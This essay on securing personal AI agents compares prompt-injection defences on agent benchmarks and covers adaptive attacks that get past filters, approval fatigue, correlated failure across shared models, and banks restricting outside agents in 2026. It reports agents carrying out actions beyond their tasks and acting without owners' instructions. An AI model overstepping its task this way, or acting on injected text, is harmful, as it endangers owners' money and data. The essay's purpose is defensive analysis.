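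Defenses need to be tested on whether the agent can still complete its tasks, as well as on whether they stop attacks, since an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing. Much of the testing uses AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) used it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* to test FIDES, a Microsoft system that, like CaMeL, labels data by where it came from. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) thought AgentDojo too easy because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so for *AgentDyn* they wrote 60 harder tasks that all require this. They tested CaMeL along with two other systems: Progent, which adjusts the tools an agent may use as it works, and DRIFT, which makes a plan first but can approve departures from it.

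| Source | Design and test (all with GPT-4o) | Successful attacks without and with the design | Tasks completed without and with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES on AgentDojo's banking tasks | 48 and 0 | 98.8% and 52.5% |
| Li and colleagues | CaMeL on AgentDyn | 37.8% and 0% | 53.3% and 0% |
| Li and colleagues | Progent on AgentDyn | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 6.7% |
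| Li and colleagues | DRIFT on AgentDyn | 37.8% and 0.8% | 53.3% and 30.0% |

Banking tasks suffer badly because the right next step often depends on something a stranger wrote. Costa and colleagues put 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks in that category, compared with 5 per cent of its office tasks. A better model helps, and FIDES came closer to the performance its rules allow in principle when it used OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers.

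CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn, a test that was especially unfavourable to it. CaMeL commits to a program before it reads anything, and every AgentDyn task needs a change of plan. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which removes the approvals that CaMeL relies on when a rule blocks a step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found, by contrast, that planning everything in advance was workable for agents that operate a computer's screen, although it was harder and more expensive when the request was vague.

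Two other tests put CaMeL between those extremes. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), 17.5 per cent of newly generated attacks succeeded with no defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, which completed 27.5 per cent of tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that works on a single agent, let through 7.5 per cent of attacks and completed 90 per cent of tasks. That result favours keeping a single agent, but the evidence is thin. All the figures are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let through one attack and PromptArmor three.

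Filters tend to do worse when the attacker adapts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model revise its attacks after seeing which ones worked. The attacks' success rate against one filter, PIGuard, rose from zero to 28 per cent on GPT-4o mini. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent and a newer system called ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. ROPE, which some of the same researchers built, accepts a sensitive value only if it can trace the value back to the user. It would presumably block a payment to a new plumber using the account number on the invoice unless the owner supplied that number.

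Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. With GPT-4o mini and no defence, the standard attack succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The rate was 63.9 per cent when the user named the action but left details to outside content, as in "pay the bill in this file", where the file supplies the payee and amount. It fell to 43.3 per cent for the most specific requests.

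The tasks help explain the difference between Progent's two results. An AgentDojo task involves 1.38 applications on average, while an AgentDyn task involves 3.17. A restriction that barely hinders an agent working in one application may severely hinder one that has to move among three. People probably want a personal agent for tasks that span several applications, since most of them can already search their own inbox.

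### Tasks that cross compartments

A task that involves three compartments requires at least two crossings between them. If the user must approve each crossing, delegating ten such tasks a day means answering at least twenty requests. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, gives the example of booking a flight. The agent stops to get the user's permission to read the calendar for the right month, again to create that particular booking, and again to read the credit card. A human travel agent would need the same information but could get it all in one phone call.

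Better planning reduces how often an agent has to ask for approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built on FIDES with Prudentia, a system that tells the agent in advance which steps will need approval so that it can look for a route with fewer. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 59.1 per cent for Prudentia. By this measure separation saves work, because software that tracks where data came from can let safe actions through without asking. *Flowsh* (2026), a similar system for agents that type commands, needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a loosely restricted one.

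Both results assume that the person answers correctly. Prudentia also asks the owner fewer questions by letting them vouch for a whole email at once. If the email contains a to-do list with ten items, one approval replaces ten, but one careless click can also let ten bad actions through.

### Approval fatigue

Willison warned in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The 93 per cent approval rate in Claude Code is consistent with his warning, but newer studies come closer to showing harm.

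*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. The reports show that people turn off approval prompts when there are too many, but they can't show how often automatic approval works well, because they cover only cases where something went wrong. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

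Tiredness may not be the main problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote their own rules for what an agent could do without asking. The agents then carried out 148 actions that went beyond their tasks. For 133 of these, the rules worked as written and sent the decision to the user, who approved the action.

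One reason may be that the prompt doesn't show what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about agents in general, and the invoice is an example. "Pay $180 to account 4471?" looks the same whether the account is the plumber's or a thief's. "You have paid this plumber twice before, to a different account" would probably make most people stop. To show that message, the software would have to compare the new invoice with old payments, so some part of the system would need to be able to read across compartments, though not act in them.

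Users may also respond to too many permission questions by reconnecting the agents that the design separated. *IsolateGPT* lets users grant a permission once, for a session or permanently, and acknowledges that permanent permission causes the least fatigue and the most risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do. If a user picks "always" for requests from the email agent to the bank agent, the two agents remain separate, but a hijacked email agent can now send payment requests to the bank agent without asking the user.

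The benefit of dividing the accounts depends on how often the owner would approve an attacker's requests. Suppose the email agent has a 1 per cent chance of takeover each year, and the attacker can reach the money only through a request that the owner has to approve. If the owner would approve nine out of ten such requests, dividing the accounts lowers the yearly chance of losing both from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. If the owner would approve one in ten, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent.

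Many users can't be expected to build or maintain compartments themselves. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, describe people who don't know the risk exists, don't know what to do about it, or can't carry out the instructions they find. Providers could divide the accounts for them, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed mostly rely on asking the user for permission. Often the only alternative they offer is a second language model that approves actions on the user's behalf, and users may have little control over it.

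Ordinary software can handle some of the questions without that drawback. Anthropic reported that Claude Code asked 84 per cent fewer questions once it could act freely inside a sandbox. A bank agent could likewise pay known payees up to a set amount and ask only about a new account number or an unusual sum. Its owner might see a few questions a month instead of twenty a day, and would have more reason to read them.

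## The case for spreading people across different software

Dividing a person's accounts among several agents does little to protect the population if everyone's agents run the same software, because one flaw can then reach every email agent and every bank agent on the same day. If people use different software, the flaw reaches only some of them. But most of the benefit of choosing different software goes to other people, so this variety rarely comes about on its own.

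### The 2003 report on Microsoft

The best-known argument against monoculture, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), warned that Microsoft's dominance of personal computers had become a danger to national security. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer "client" software sold in the United States in 2002. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade body that had been warning regulators about Microsoft since the 1990s, but it stressed that the seven authors' views were their own.

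Their main worry was cascade failure, an attack that spreads uncontrollably from one machine to the next. The Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Spare machines protect well against random breakdowns, but a spare with the same flaw fails along with the original. Similarly, a second Muse account doesn't protect against a flaw in Muse.

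Geer and colleagues also blamed Microsoft's business methods. Microsoft had tied Office and Internet Explorer so closely to Windows that customers found it hard to leave. Geer and colleagues argued that these connections also made the code harder to secure. They put Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times the size of competitors', and assumed 15 to 35 times as many flaws, using the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. This flaw estimate is the weakest part of the report, because it infers the number of flaws from the size of the program.

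Their complaint that users can't keep up with patches applies less to the agents of 2026. Microsoft had issued 39 patches in 2003 by mid-September, about one every six days, and few users could keep up. The patch for Slammer was six months old when the worm struck. Meta can patch every copy of Muse without waiting for users, so a known flaw shouldn't last that long. But an undiscovered flaw still affects every copy, and so does a faulty patch.

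Most of the report's remedies aimed to make it easier to stop using Microsoft's software. Microsoft would have to publish its interfaces, the specifications other companies' programs need to work with its own, and offer Office on Linux and Mac OS. People harmed by security flaws would be able to sue, and no operating system would run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. The report rejected splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, on the grounds that this would only create two monopolies.

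Geer lost his job at the security firm @stake within days, and Garret (2003), in *Telling it like it is (and paying the price)*, wrote that the firm had fired him over the report. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed about the risk but found the report unsatisfactory. Bradner (2004) called talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant", because companies would never replace enough Microsoft systems to matter, and if they did, attackers would target the replacement. A critic in eWeek's *There's More than One Monoculture* expected deliberate variety to make human error worse. Schneier, a co-author of the report, raised a similar concern in 2010.

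In *Monoculture*, a 2003 exchange in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer that diversity has a cost. An airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as it can in case a design defect grounds one of them. This reasoning is good for an individual airline, but airlines as a group buy from several makers, so one defect doesn't ground them all. Similarly, one person can be right to use a single product even if the population is better off with several.

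A later simulation suggested that a limit of 50 per cent was too high. *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (Geer, 2005) reports that Sean Gorman at George Mason University found that outcomes worsened sharply once one platform reached 43 per cent of the computers communicating with each other. That threshold applies to attacks that spread between machines. An outage at Meta doesn't need to spread, so the number of people it affects rises in proportion to Muse's share of users, with no threshold below which it stays small.

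### Why no single buyer pays the full cost

In February 2004 the blog Freedom to Tinker used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra security risk that comes with using a popular product. Attackers prefer common products because these offer more victims. Malware also spreads faster through them, because most of the machines it reaches run the program it exploits.

People who choose a popular product accept this penalty in return for its convenience, and the post allowed that this might be a sensible trade. But each new user also raises the penalty for everyone else. Suppose the penalty is $1 a year per user for every million users. With 10 million users, each bears $10 a year. Someone who joins accepts that $10 but also adds a millionth of a dollar a year to the penalty for each of the 10 million others, another $10 in total. The newcomer therefore takes only half of the added cost into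 account, and this share is the same for any number of users as long as the penalty grows in proportion to that number.

A reader's comment on the copy of the post in Princeton CITP's *Monoculture* pointed out that people are harmed by a monoculture only when it is too late to switch easily, whereas Linux and Mac users dealt every day with the inconvenience of being different.

Personal agents may give people less reason to choose the most popular product than Windows did. Someone who received Office files in 2003 needed Office to open them, but a Muse user can email the owner of a Dot without either knowing what the other uses. But switching to a competitor's agent may be as hard as leaving Windows was, because the new agent would lack the preferences, long record of past dealings and dozen connected accounts that the old one had built up after a year.

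### When everyone follows the same good advice

A software monoculture can leave people worse off even when no software fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

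In a simplified example, two firms hire from a very large pool with one outstanding applicant. The algorithm ranks this person first 70 per cent of the time. Each firm's recruiter does so 50 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Any list that doesn't rank this person first ranks them too low for either firm to reach. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring them.

| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
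|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

The algorithm gives a firm a better chance of hiring the outstanding applicant whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 35 per cent chance, down from 37.5 per cent when both used recruiters, and the chance that either firm hires the applicant falls from 75 to 70 per cent. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a recruiter, but when it overlooks someone, both firms miss them, whereas a second recruiter can catch someone the first one missed.

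Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the general result for rankings that meet two conditions. However good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt and that would lower the total value of the people they hire. The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list. The other condition is that the firm that hires second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking.

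Five years later, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) showed that the damage is limited. When no firm can gain by switching on its own, the firms together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its recruiter, which gives an 85 per cent chance that one of them hires the outstanding applicant. The firms' own choices give a 70 per cent chance, about four-fifths of the best possible. The guarantee requires advice that is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and badly biased advice can make the loss much larger.

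Personal agents could have this effect wherever their owners compete for something scarce. If millions of agents rank holiday flats in the same way, they will all try to book the same few and overlook the same good ones. The limit of one half is somewhat reassuring in those cases, but it doesn't apply to theft or an outage, where the owners aren't competing and one shared fault can make all of them lose everything.

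### A risk that does not average out

Insurers and banks depend on separate losses averaging out across many people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes what happens when many AI agents depend on the same model and can all fail together. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, but write in a personal capacity. Their monograph also covers irreversible harm and contagion between agents, but its main result about monoculture, the reliance of many agents on one model, doesn't depend on either.

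They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. At the 95 per cent level, this is the average over the worst 5 per cent of years. Each agent's loss has two parts:

- a common shock of size M, which has probability p and hits all the agents at once;
- the agent's own loss, which has mean μ and is independent of the shock and of other agents' losses.

Agents may feel the shock more or less strongly, as long as its average size is M. Theorem 2.4 of the monograph gives the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent. At level t, as the number of agents grows, it tends to

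Mp/(1 − t) + μ,

provided that p is no larger than 1 − t. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. With very many agents, the separate losses average out to μ.
2. The common shock doesn't average out, because all the agents suffer it together. The average loss is therefore μ in an ordinary year and M + μ in a shock year.
3. All the shock years are among the worst years. They make up a fraction p/(1 − t) of them, so the shock adds M times that fraction to the average.

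The number of agents doesn't appear in the result, so adding more agents of the same kind doesn't reduce the risk.

With M at 100, p at 1 per cent a year and μ at 1, the expected loss is 2. The average loss is 101 in shock years and 1 in other years. Shock years make up one-fifth of the worst 5 per cent of years, so the shortfall, or average loss over that worst 5 per cent, is 21. If the same danger struck each person separately, the average loss would be close to 2 even in a bad year.

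In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a shock of size 1 has a 3 per cent probability and the mean individual loss is 0.15. The expected loss is 0.18, and the formula gives a 95 per cent shortfall of 0.75. Their simulation, with up to 2,048 agents, settled at 0.752, which confirms the algebra but doesn't show how often real agents fail together.

### Four frameworks instead of one

Suppose the users are instead split equally among four frameworks, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a shock every year. Each affected user still loses 100 in a shock, but the shock now adds only 25 to the average loss across all users. The expected loss is still 2.

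The 95 per cent shortfall, which is the average loss over the worst five years in a century, also stays at 21. With one framework, a typical century has one terrible year, with an average loss of 101. Adding four ordinary years at 1 each brings the worst five to 105. With four frameworks, a typical century has about four bad years, with an average loss of 26 each, and adding one ordinary year also gives 105.

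The difference appears in the worst 1 per cent of years. With one framework, everyone suffers the shock in those years, so the shortfall is 101. With four, usually one framework fails and occasionally two do, so the shortfall is about 27.5. Using four frameworks cuts the chance that everyone suffers a shock in the same year from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million.

Using a variety of frameworks spreads the same total loss over more years. In both arrangements, all the shock years fall within the worst 5 per cent of years, so the average loss across those years is the same. That average starts to fall only with a sixth framework, when shock years become too common to all fit within the worst 5 per cent.

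Geer made a similar point about honeybees in *The Evolution of Security* (ACM Queue, 2007). A honeybee queen mates with about 12 males, so her colony is genetically varied. In an experiment, such colonies caught an infection as often as colonies whose queen had mated once, but a larger share of their workers survived. Variety reduced the bees' losses, but it doesn't change the average loss for the software users in the example. It still helps those users if one year in which everyone fails is worse than four years in which a quarter of them do, which is probably the case because of the strain on support desks.

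The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table holds the shock at 100 and the mean individual loss at 1, and varies the other assumptions.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of years | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One framework, 1% risk a year | 2 | 21 | 101 |
| Four equal frameworks, 1% risk each | 2 | 21 | 27.5 |
| Four frameworks, 1% risk each, one with 85% of users | 2 | 21 | 86 |
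| Four equal frameworks, 1% risk each, half of it from a flaw they share | 2 | 21 | 64 |
| Four equal frameworks, 0.5% risk each | 1.5 | 11 | 26 |
| Four equal frameworks, 2% risk each | 3 | 27 | 32 |

Having four products doesn't help much if nearly everyone picks the same one. The last two rows show what supporters and critics of variety disagree about. If the monoculture penalty is large, smaller frameworks attract fewer attacks, so their risk falls and variety is better on every measure. If good security staff are scarce, four teams may each do a worse job than one. If that doubled the risk, people would lose more on average and in the worst 5 per cent of years, but variety would still cut the loss in the worst 1 per cent by two-thirds.

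Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Nagaraj and Lee call all their parameters illustrative and treat estimating the real ones as the main open problem. The probability of a common shock is the most important number and the hardest to estimate, because the entire historical record may contain only one fleet-wide failure or none.

Different frameworks may also not fail independently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Products that look different can also share a hidden component. Geer discussed such a case in a Lawfare essay about Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. He wrote that the software was not common enough to count as an internet-wide monoculture, but the flaw was still costly.

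Even agents with no software in common can fail together if they react to each other. Agents that manage savings, for example, might all withdraw money from a bank because other agents are doing so. Nagaraj and Lee analysed agents that have nothing in common except that they copy each other more in a crisis. In their example, the expected loss was 0.17 and the 95 per cent shortfall was 0.29. Running different models did not narrow the gap between these figures, but separating the agents into 16 groups, each facing its own conditions, removed about four-fifths of it. Nagaraj and Lee describe the idea that agents copy each other more under stress as a conjecture that no experiment has tested.

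### Who could bring variety about

Individual buyers have little reason to choose a less popular product to protect strangers, but they may have reason to do so to protect their own household. If a couple use different agents and one product fails, the other agent still works. Large organisations could also give their staff different products, though most didn't after 2003. Schneier's explanation, in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, was that a monoculture is cheaper because an organisation has only one thing to support.

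Insurers have a stronger motive because they must be able to pay in the worst years. In the example, an insurer that charged each user the expected loss of 2 would owe 101 per user in a shock year with one framework. With four frameworks, it would owe 26 in a year when one failed, so it could keep much less money in reserve and offer lower premiums to people who chose a less common product. Users of the common product would then pay for some of the risk they add for others. Geer and colleagues argued in 2003 that the price of insurance should reflect monopoly for much the same reason.

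So far insurers seem more inclined to avoid covering correlated AI failures. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Marketing AI Institute reports that the insurer Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients. A report that Kalinich co-wrote describes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

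CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* presents these exclusions as a loss, because insurers could use premiums to reward safer practices. An exclusion leaves customers with the shared risk and no premium to show them which products add to it. These policies are for businesses, though. For most people, the nearest equivalent is probably a bank that refunds fraud, which could set lower payment limits for agents that very many of its customers use.

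Nagaraj and Lee recommend that regulators act before a failure by limiting shared dependence on any single model, because monitoring can't remove a common shock. A limit of 50 per cent, as in the 2003 report, would cut the example's shortfall in the worst 1 per cent of years from 101 to about 51.5. Such a limit is fairly simple for a government that buys its own software. For consumers, it could force Meta to turn people away, perhaps to a less secure agent.

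A regulator would also need to know what each agent depends on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents from many organisations interact and nobody is in charge of them all, no organisation can see how far they rely on the same models. Nagaraj and Lee propose a register of the models, prompts, tools and credentials that each of an organisation's own agents uses. A public version could show when two competing products share a model. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Reed, Austria and colleagues point out that the companies that use AI often don't have this information, and argue that regulation has to reach developers and other suppliers as well.

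Providers can create some temporary variety by releasing each update to a few users first. If an update breaks the agents of the first 5 per cent, the provider can withhold it from the rest. Staggering releases doesn't protect users from a flaw present in every version, and it makes most users wait longer for an urgent repair.

Portability rules would let people take their agent's memory, preferences and list of connected accounts to a competitor. The main attraction is that a person whose Muse stopped working could switch to a Dot the same afternoon, if they had exported a copy before the failure. The rules resemble the published interfaces that Geer and colleagues wanted from Microsoft, and they wouldn't force anyone to use a less popular product. But easier switching could increase concentration if everyone moved to the same favourite. An exported memory would also be worth stealing, and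 text that a stranger had planted in the old agent's memory could move to the new one.

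## The case for withholding some powers from every agent

If an agent has no way to move money, nobody can use it to empty a bank account. People who hold the fourth view therefore care more about what each agent can do than about how many agents there are. If a person divides their accounts among several agents, one of them still has to pay the bills, and if different people use different software, their agents can still pay a stranger. Withholding a power works for one person and for a population, because a flaw shared by ten million agents can't trigger an action that none of them can take.

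### Which actions the owner can undo

The powers most worth withholding are those whose misuse nobody can reverse.

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | Yes, by deleting the draft | None while the draft stays private |
| Reading a message or file | Not if the contents leak | Whoever received the contents keeps them |
| Deleting a message or file | Usually for a limited time, if the service keeps a copy | Permanent loss once that copy is gone |
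| Sending an email | Rarely, after the first few seconds | The recipient has read it |
| Paying by card | Often, by disputing the charge | Time without the money |
| Paying by bank transfer | Seldom, once the recipient has moved the money | The whole sum |
| Changing a password or recovery address | Only if the owner can prove who they are | Loss of every account that relies on this one |

The harm an agent can do depends largely on the service. If an email provider keeps deleted messages for 30 days, a person whose agent clears out their inbox has that long to restore it. If the agent also empties the bin, the messages are gone. A provider could therefore let agents delete freely and withhold only the power to delete permanently.

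Changing a recovery address may be the most dangerous action in the table, even though it takes seconds and looks easy to reverse. The owner needs that address to get back into the account, and often into several others.

An agent with read-only access can't change anything in an account, but it can leak what it reads if it also reads strangers' messages and has some way to send information out. A leak is permanent. An owner can replace a leaked password but not a leaked medical history. Leaked bank statements would help the criminal who forged the plumber's invoice, because they show which plumber the owner uses and what a normal bill looks like. Read-only access to email is even riskier, since password-reset links and verification codes arrive there.

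### Theorem 2.11

The mathematical argument for withholding powers comes from Nagaraj and Lee, whose common-shock result showed that adding more agents of the same kind doesn't reduce a shared risk. Their Theorem 2.11 covers harmful actions that nobody can reverse. It uses these quantities:

- θ is the loss when an agent takes the harmful action.
- p is the yearly chance of a shared shock, such as an attack that works on every copy of a product.
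- g is the share of agents exposed to that shock.
- φ is the chance that an exposed agent takes the action in a shock, and φ₀ is the smaller chance that any agent takes it otherwise.
- c is the strength of prevention, from 0 for none to 1 if the shock adds no risk.

As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent at level t tends to

θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c)p/(1 − t),

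provided that p is no larger than 1 − t. The first term is the average loss in an ordinary year. The second is the extra loss in a shock year, multiplied by the fraction of the worst years that are shock years.

The formula does not include the number of agents or the quality of detection. Only prevention and a smaller exposed share reduce the second term, and they are interchangeable, so protecting half the agents from the shock has the same effect as halving the extra risk for all of them.

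Suppose the loss is 100, a shock has a 1 per cent chance each year, and an exposed agent has a 50 per cent chance of taking the harmful action in a shock and a 0.1 per cent chance otherwise. The table gives the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of years.

| Arrangement | Average loss in the worst 5% of years |
|---|---|
| Every agent exposed, no prevention | 10.1 |
| The same, with perfect detection after the act | 10.1 |
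| Half the agents exposed | 5.1 |
| Every agent exposed, prevention halves the extra risk | 5.1 |
| Half the agents exposed, prevention halves the extra risk | 2.6 |
| Every agent exposed, review stops 90% of harmful acts in time | 1.0 |
| The same, but review stops only 20% in a shock year | 8.0 |

Nagaraj and Lee assume that monitoring and review act only after the irreversible action. Their result about detection follows directly from that assumption, so the theorem doesn't prove that detection fails. The assumption suits an email, which arrives in seconds, better than a bank transfer, which a bank can hold overnight.

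The last two rows drop that assumption. Review that stops an act in time works as prevention and can cut the loss by a factor of ten, but the benefit depends on how well review works in a shock year. Elsewhere in the monograph, Nagaraj and Lee assume that stress overloads review and worsens detection, which is close to the last row.

Reducing the exposed share is also harder than it appears from the formula. In the model, agents outside that share face no shock of their own, but a person who switches from Muse to a Dot takes on whatever flaws Dots have. For agents that can persuade each other to act, Nagaraj and Lee also propose limiting who may send messages to whom.

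They also argue that prevention lasts longer than detection. If no agent can change a recovery address, even a more capable attacker can't make one do so, whereas a filter has to improve as fast as attackers do. Detection may even push attackers towards irreversible actions, because attackers benefit from those before anyone responds.

### The banks' response in October 2026

In mid-October 2026 several large US banks began to restrict agents made by other companies. JPMorgan Chase said on its results call that it would block them from client accounts, citing "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Bank of America limited their access to deposits and wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. Citi barred them from logging in or making transactions, but let customers give certain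 data-sharing services read-only access. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four big banks turned away agents using a customer's login.

On 22 October, Axios reported, mainly from unnamed sources, that major banks were finding outside agents inside customers' accounts (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). Some had contacted call centres or appeared to act without the user's instructions. The sources also said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. A spokesperson for the bank said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

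Both accounts could be accurate. A bank can block agents as a precaution, and an agent that logs in with its owner's permission may break the bank's rules without being rogue. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said many cases would just be customers giving an agent their username or password. Mills's report doesn't give the number of agents or the amount of money lost, so it is better evidence of banks' worry than of theft by agents.

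One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent or the agent had gained access on its own. That is a good reason for a bank to refuse all payments by agents, since it can't pick out the ones its customers wanted. But the same difficulty makes a ban harder to enforce, because an agent with its owner's password may look like the owner.

Mills reported that most banks had allowed read-only access or were moving towards it. They already gave it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. By the end of the month, Bank of America was telling customers to stop sharing their passwords with agents, according to Collins's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reported that some of Canada's largest banks had also moved to keep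 agents out of online banking.

The banks also had a commercial motive. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 per cent. The average US checking account pays 0.1 per cent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3 per cent on them would cost about $47 billion a year, nearly half of the banks' combined earnings. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, noted that several of the largest banks were building their own AI assistants while tightening the rules for everyone else's.

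This is a reason to check whether each restriction prevents theft or only keeps deposits where they are. It doesn't make the security argument wrong, and regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. But moving money from a customer's checking account to their own savings account is easy to reverse, so security alone hardly justifies forbidding it.

### Who bears the loss

In November, banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) states that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. Citi's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026).

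US law normally protects customers from most unauthorised transfers. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a customer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, warns that this limit may not apply to payments made by AI agents. A customer who gives another person a card or login may be liable if that person makes payments the customer didn't intend. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* points out that the law is unclear on whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under this exception.

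A bank can't settle the question by changing its terms, because the Act doesn't let customers waive their rights under it. The banks' position also looks weaker when a thief has hacked the agent, since the customer never gave the thief anything. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

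Disputes will also be hard to decide on the facts, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a November conference, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If the owner told the agent to spend up to $200 on a flight and it spent $900, the bank would have a record of the payment, but the $200 limit would be in the agent's log.

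Who pays for fraud also affects how much anyone invests in preventing it. A bank that has to refund fraud has a reason to build caps and approvals, and to worry about 100,000 claims on the same day. If customers pay, each household bears its own loss and the bank has less reason to act. A contract between a bank and its customer also can't make the agent's provider pay, although usually only the provider can fix the flaw.

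### Limits short of a ban

Services can limit a power without removing it altogether.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token | Payments, deletions and changes to settings | Leaks of whatever the agent can read |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Repeated small losses |
| Delay before an action takes effect | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | Losses that nobody notices |
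| Approval on a separate device | Payments that the agent makes without the owner's knowledge | Fraudulent requests that look genuine |

A read-only token is safer than a password because the bank, not the agent, enforces the limit. If someone hijacks an agent that has the owner's password, the agent can make a payment even if it was told only to view the account. The bank would refuse that payment if the agent had only a read-only token.

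The same is true of every limit in the table. If Muse kept its users' spending caps on its own servers, an attacker who broke into them might also remove the caps. A cap set at the bank would still apply, and people who use the same agent but different banks would not all depend on the same safeguard.

Suppose 10 million people each have $5,000 in an account that their agents can use. A flaw in the agent they share would put $50 billion at risk. With a cap of $200 a day, they could lose at most $2 billion on the first day, and the banks could stop payments before the second. But if the thefts were small enough to escape notice, the daily cap would let through up to $6,000 per person in a month, more than the account holds, so a monthly cap would also help.

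Delaying an otherwise irreversible payment can keep it reversible until the delay ends. Nagaraj and Lee count a safeguard only if it acts within the "harm window", the time before the damage is final. Holding a payment for 24 hours makes that window 24 hours longer. The owner still has to hear about the payment, so the bank's warning needs to arrive somewhere the agent can't reach.

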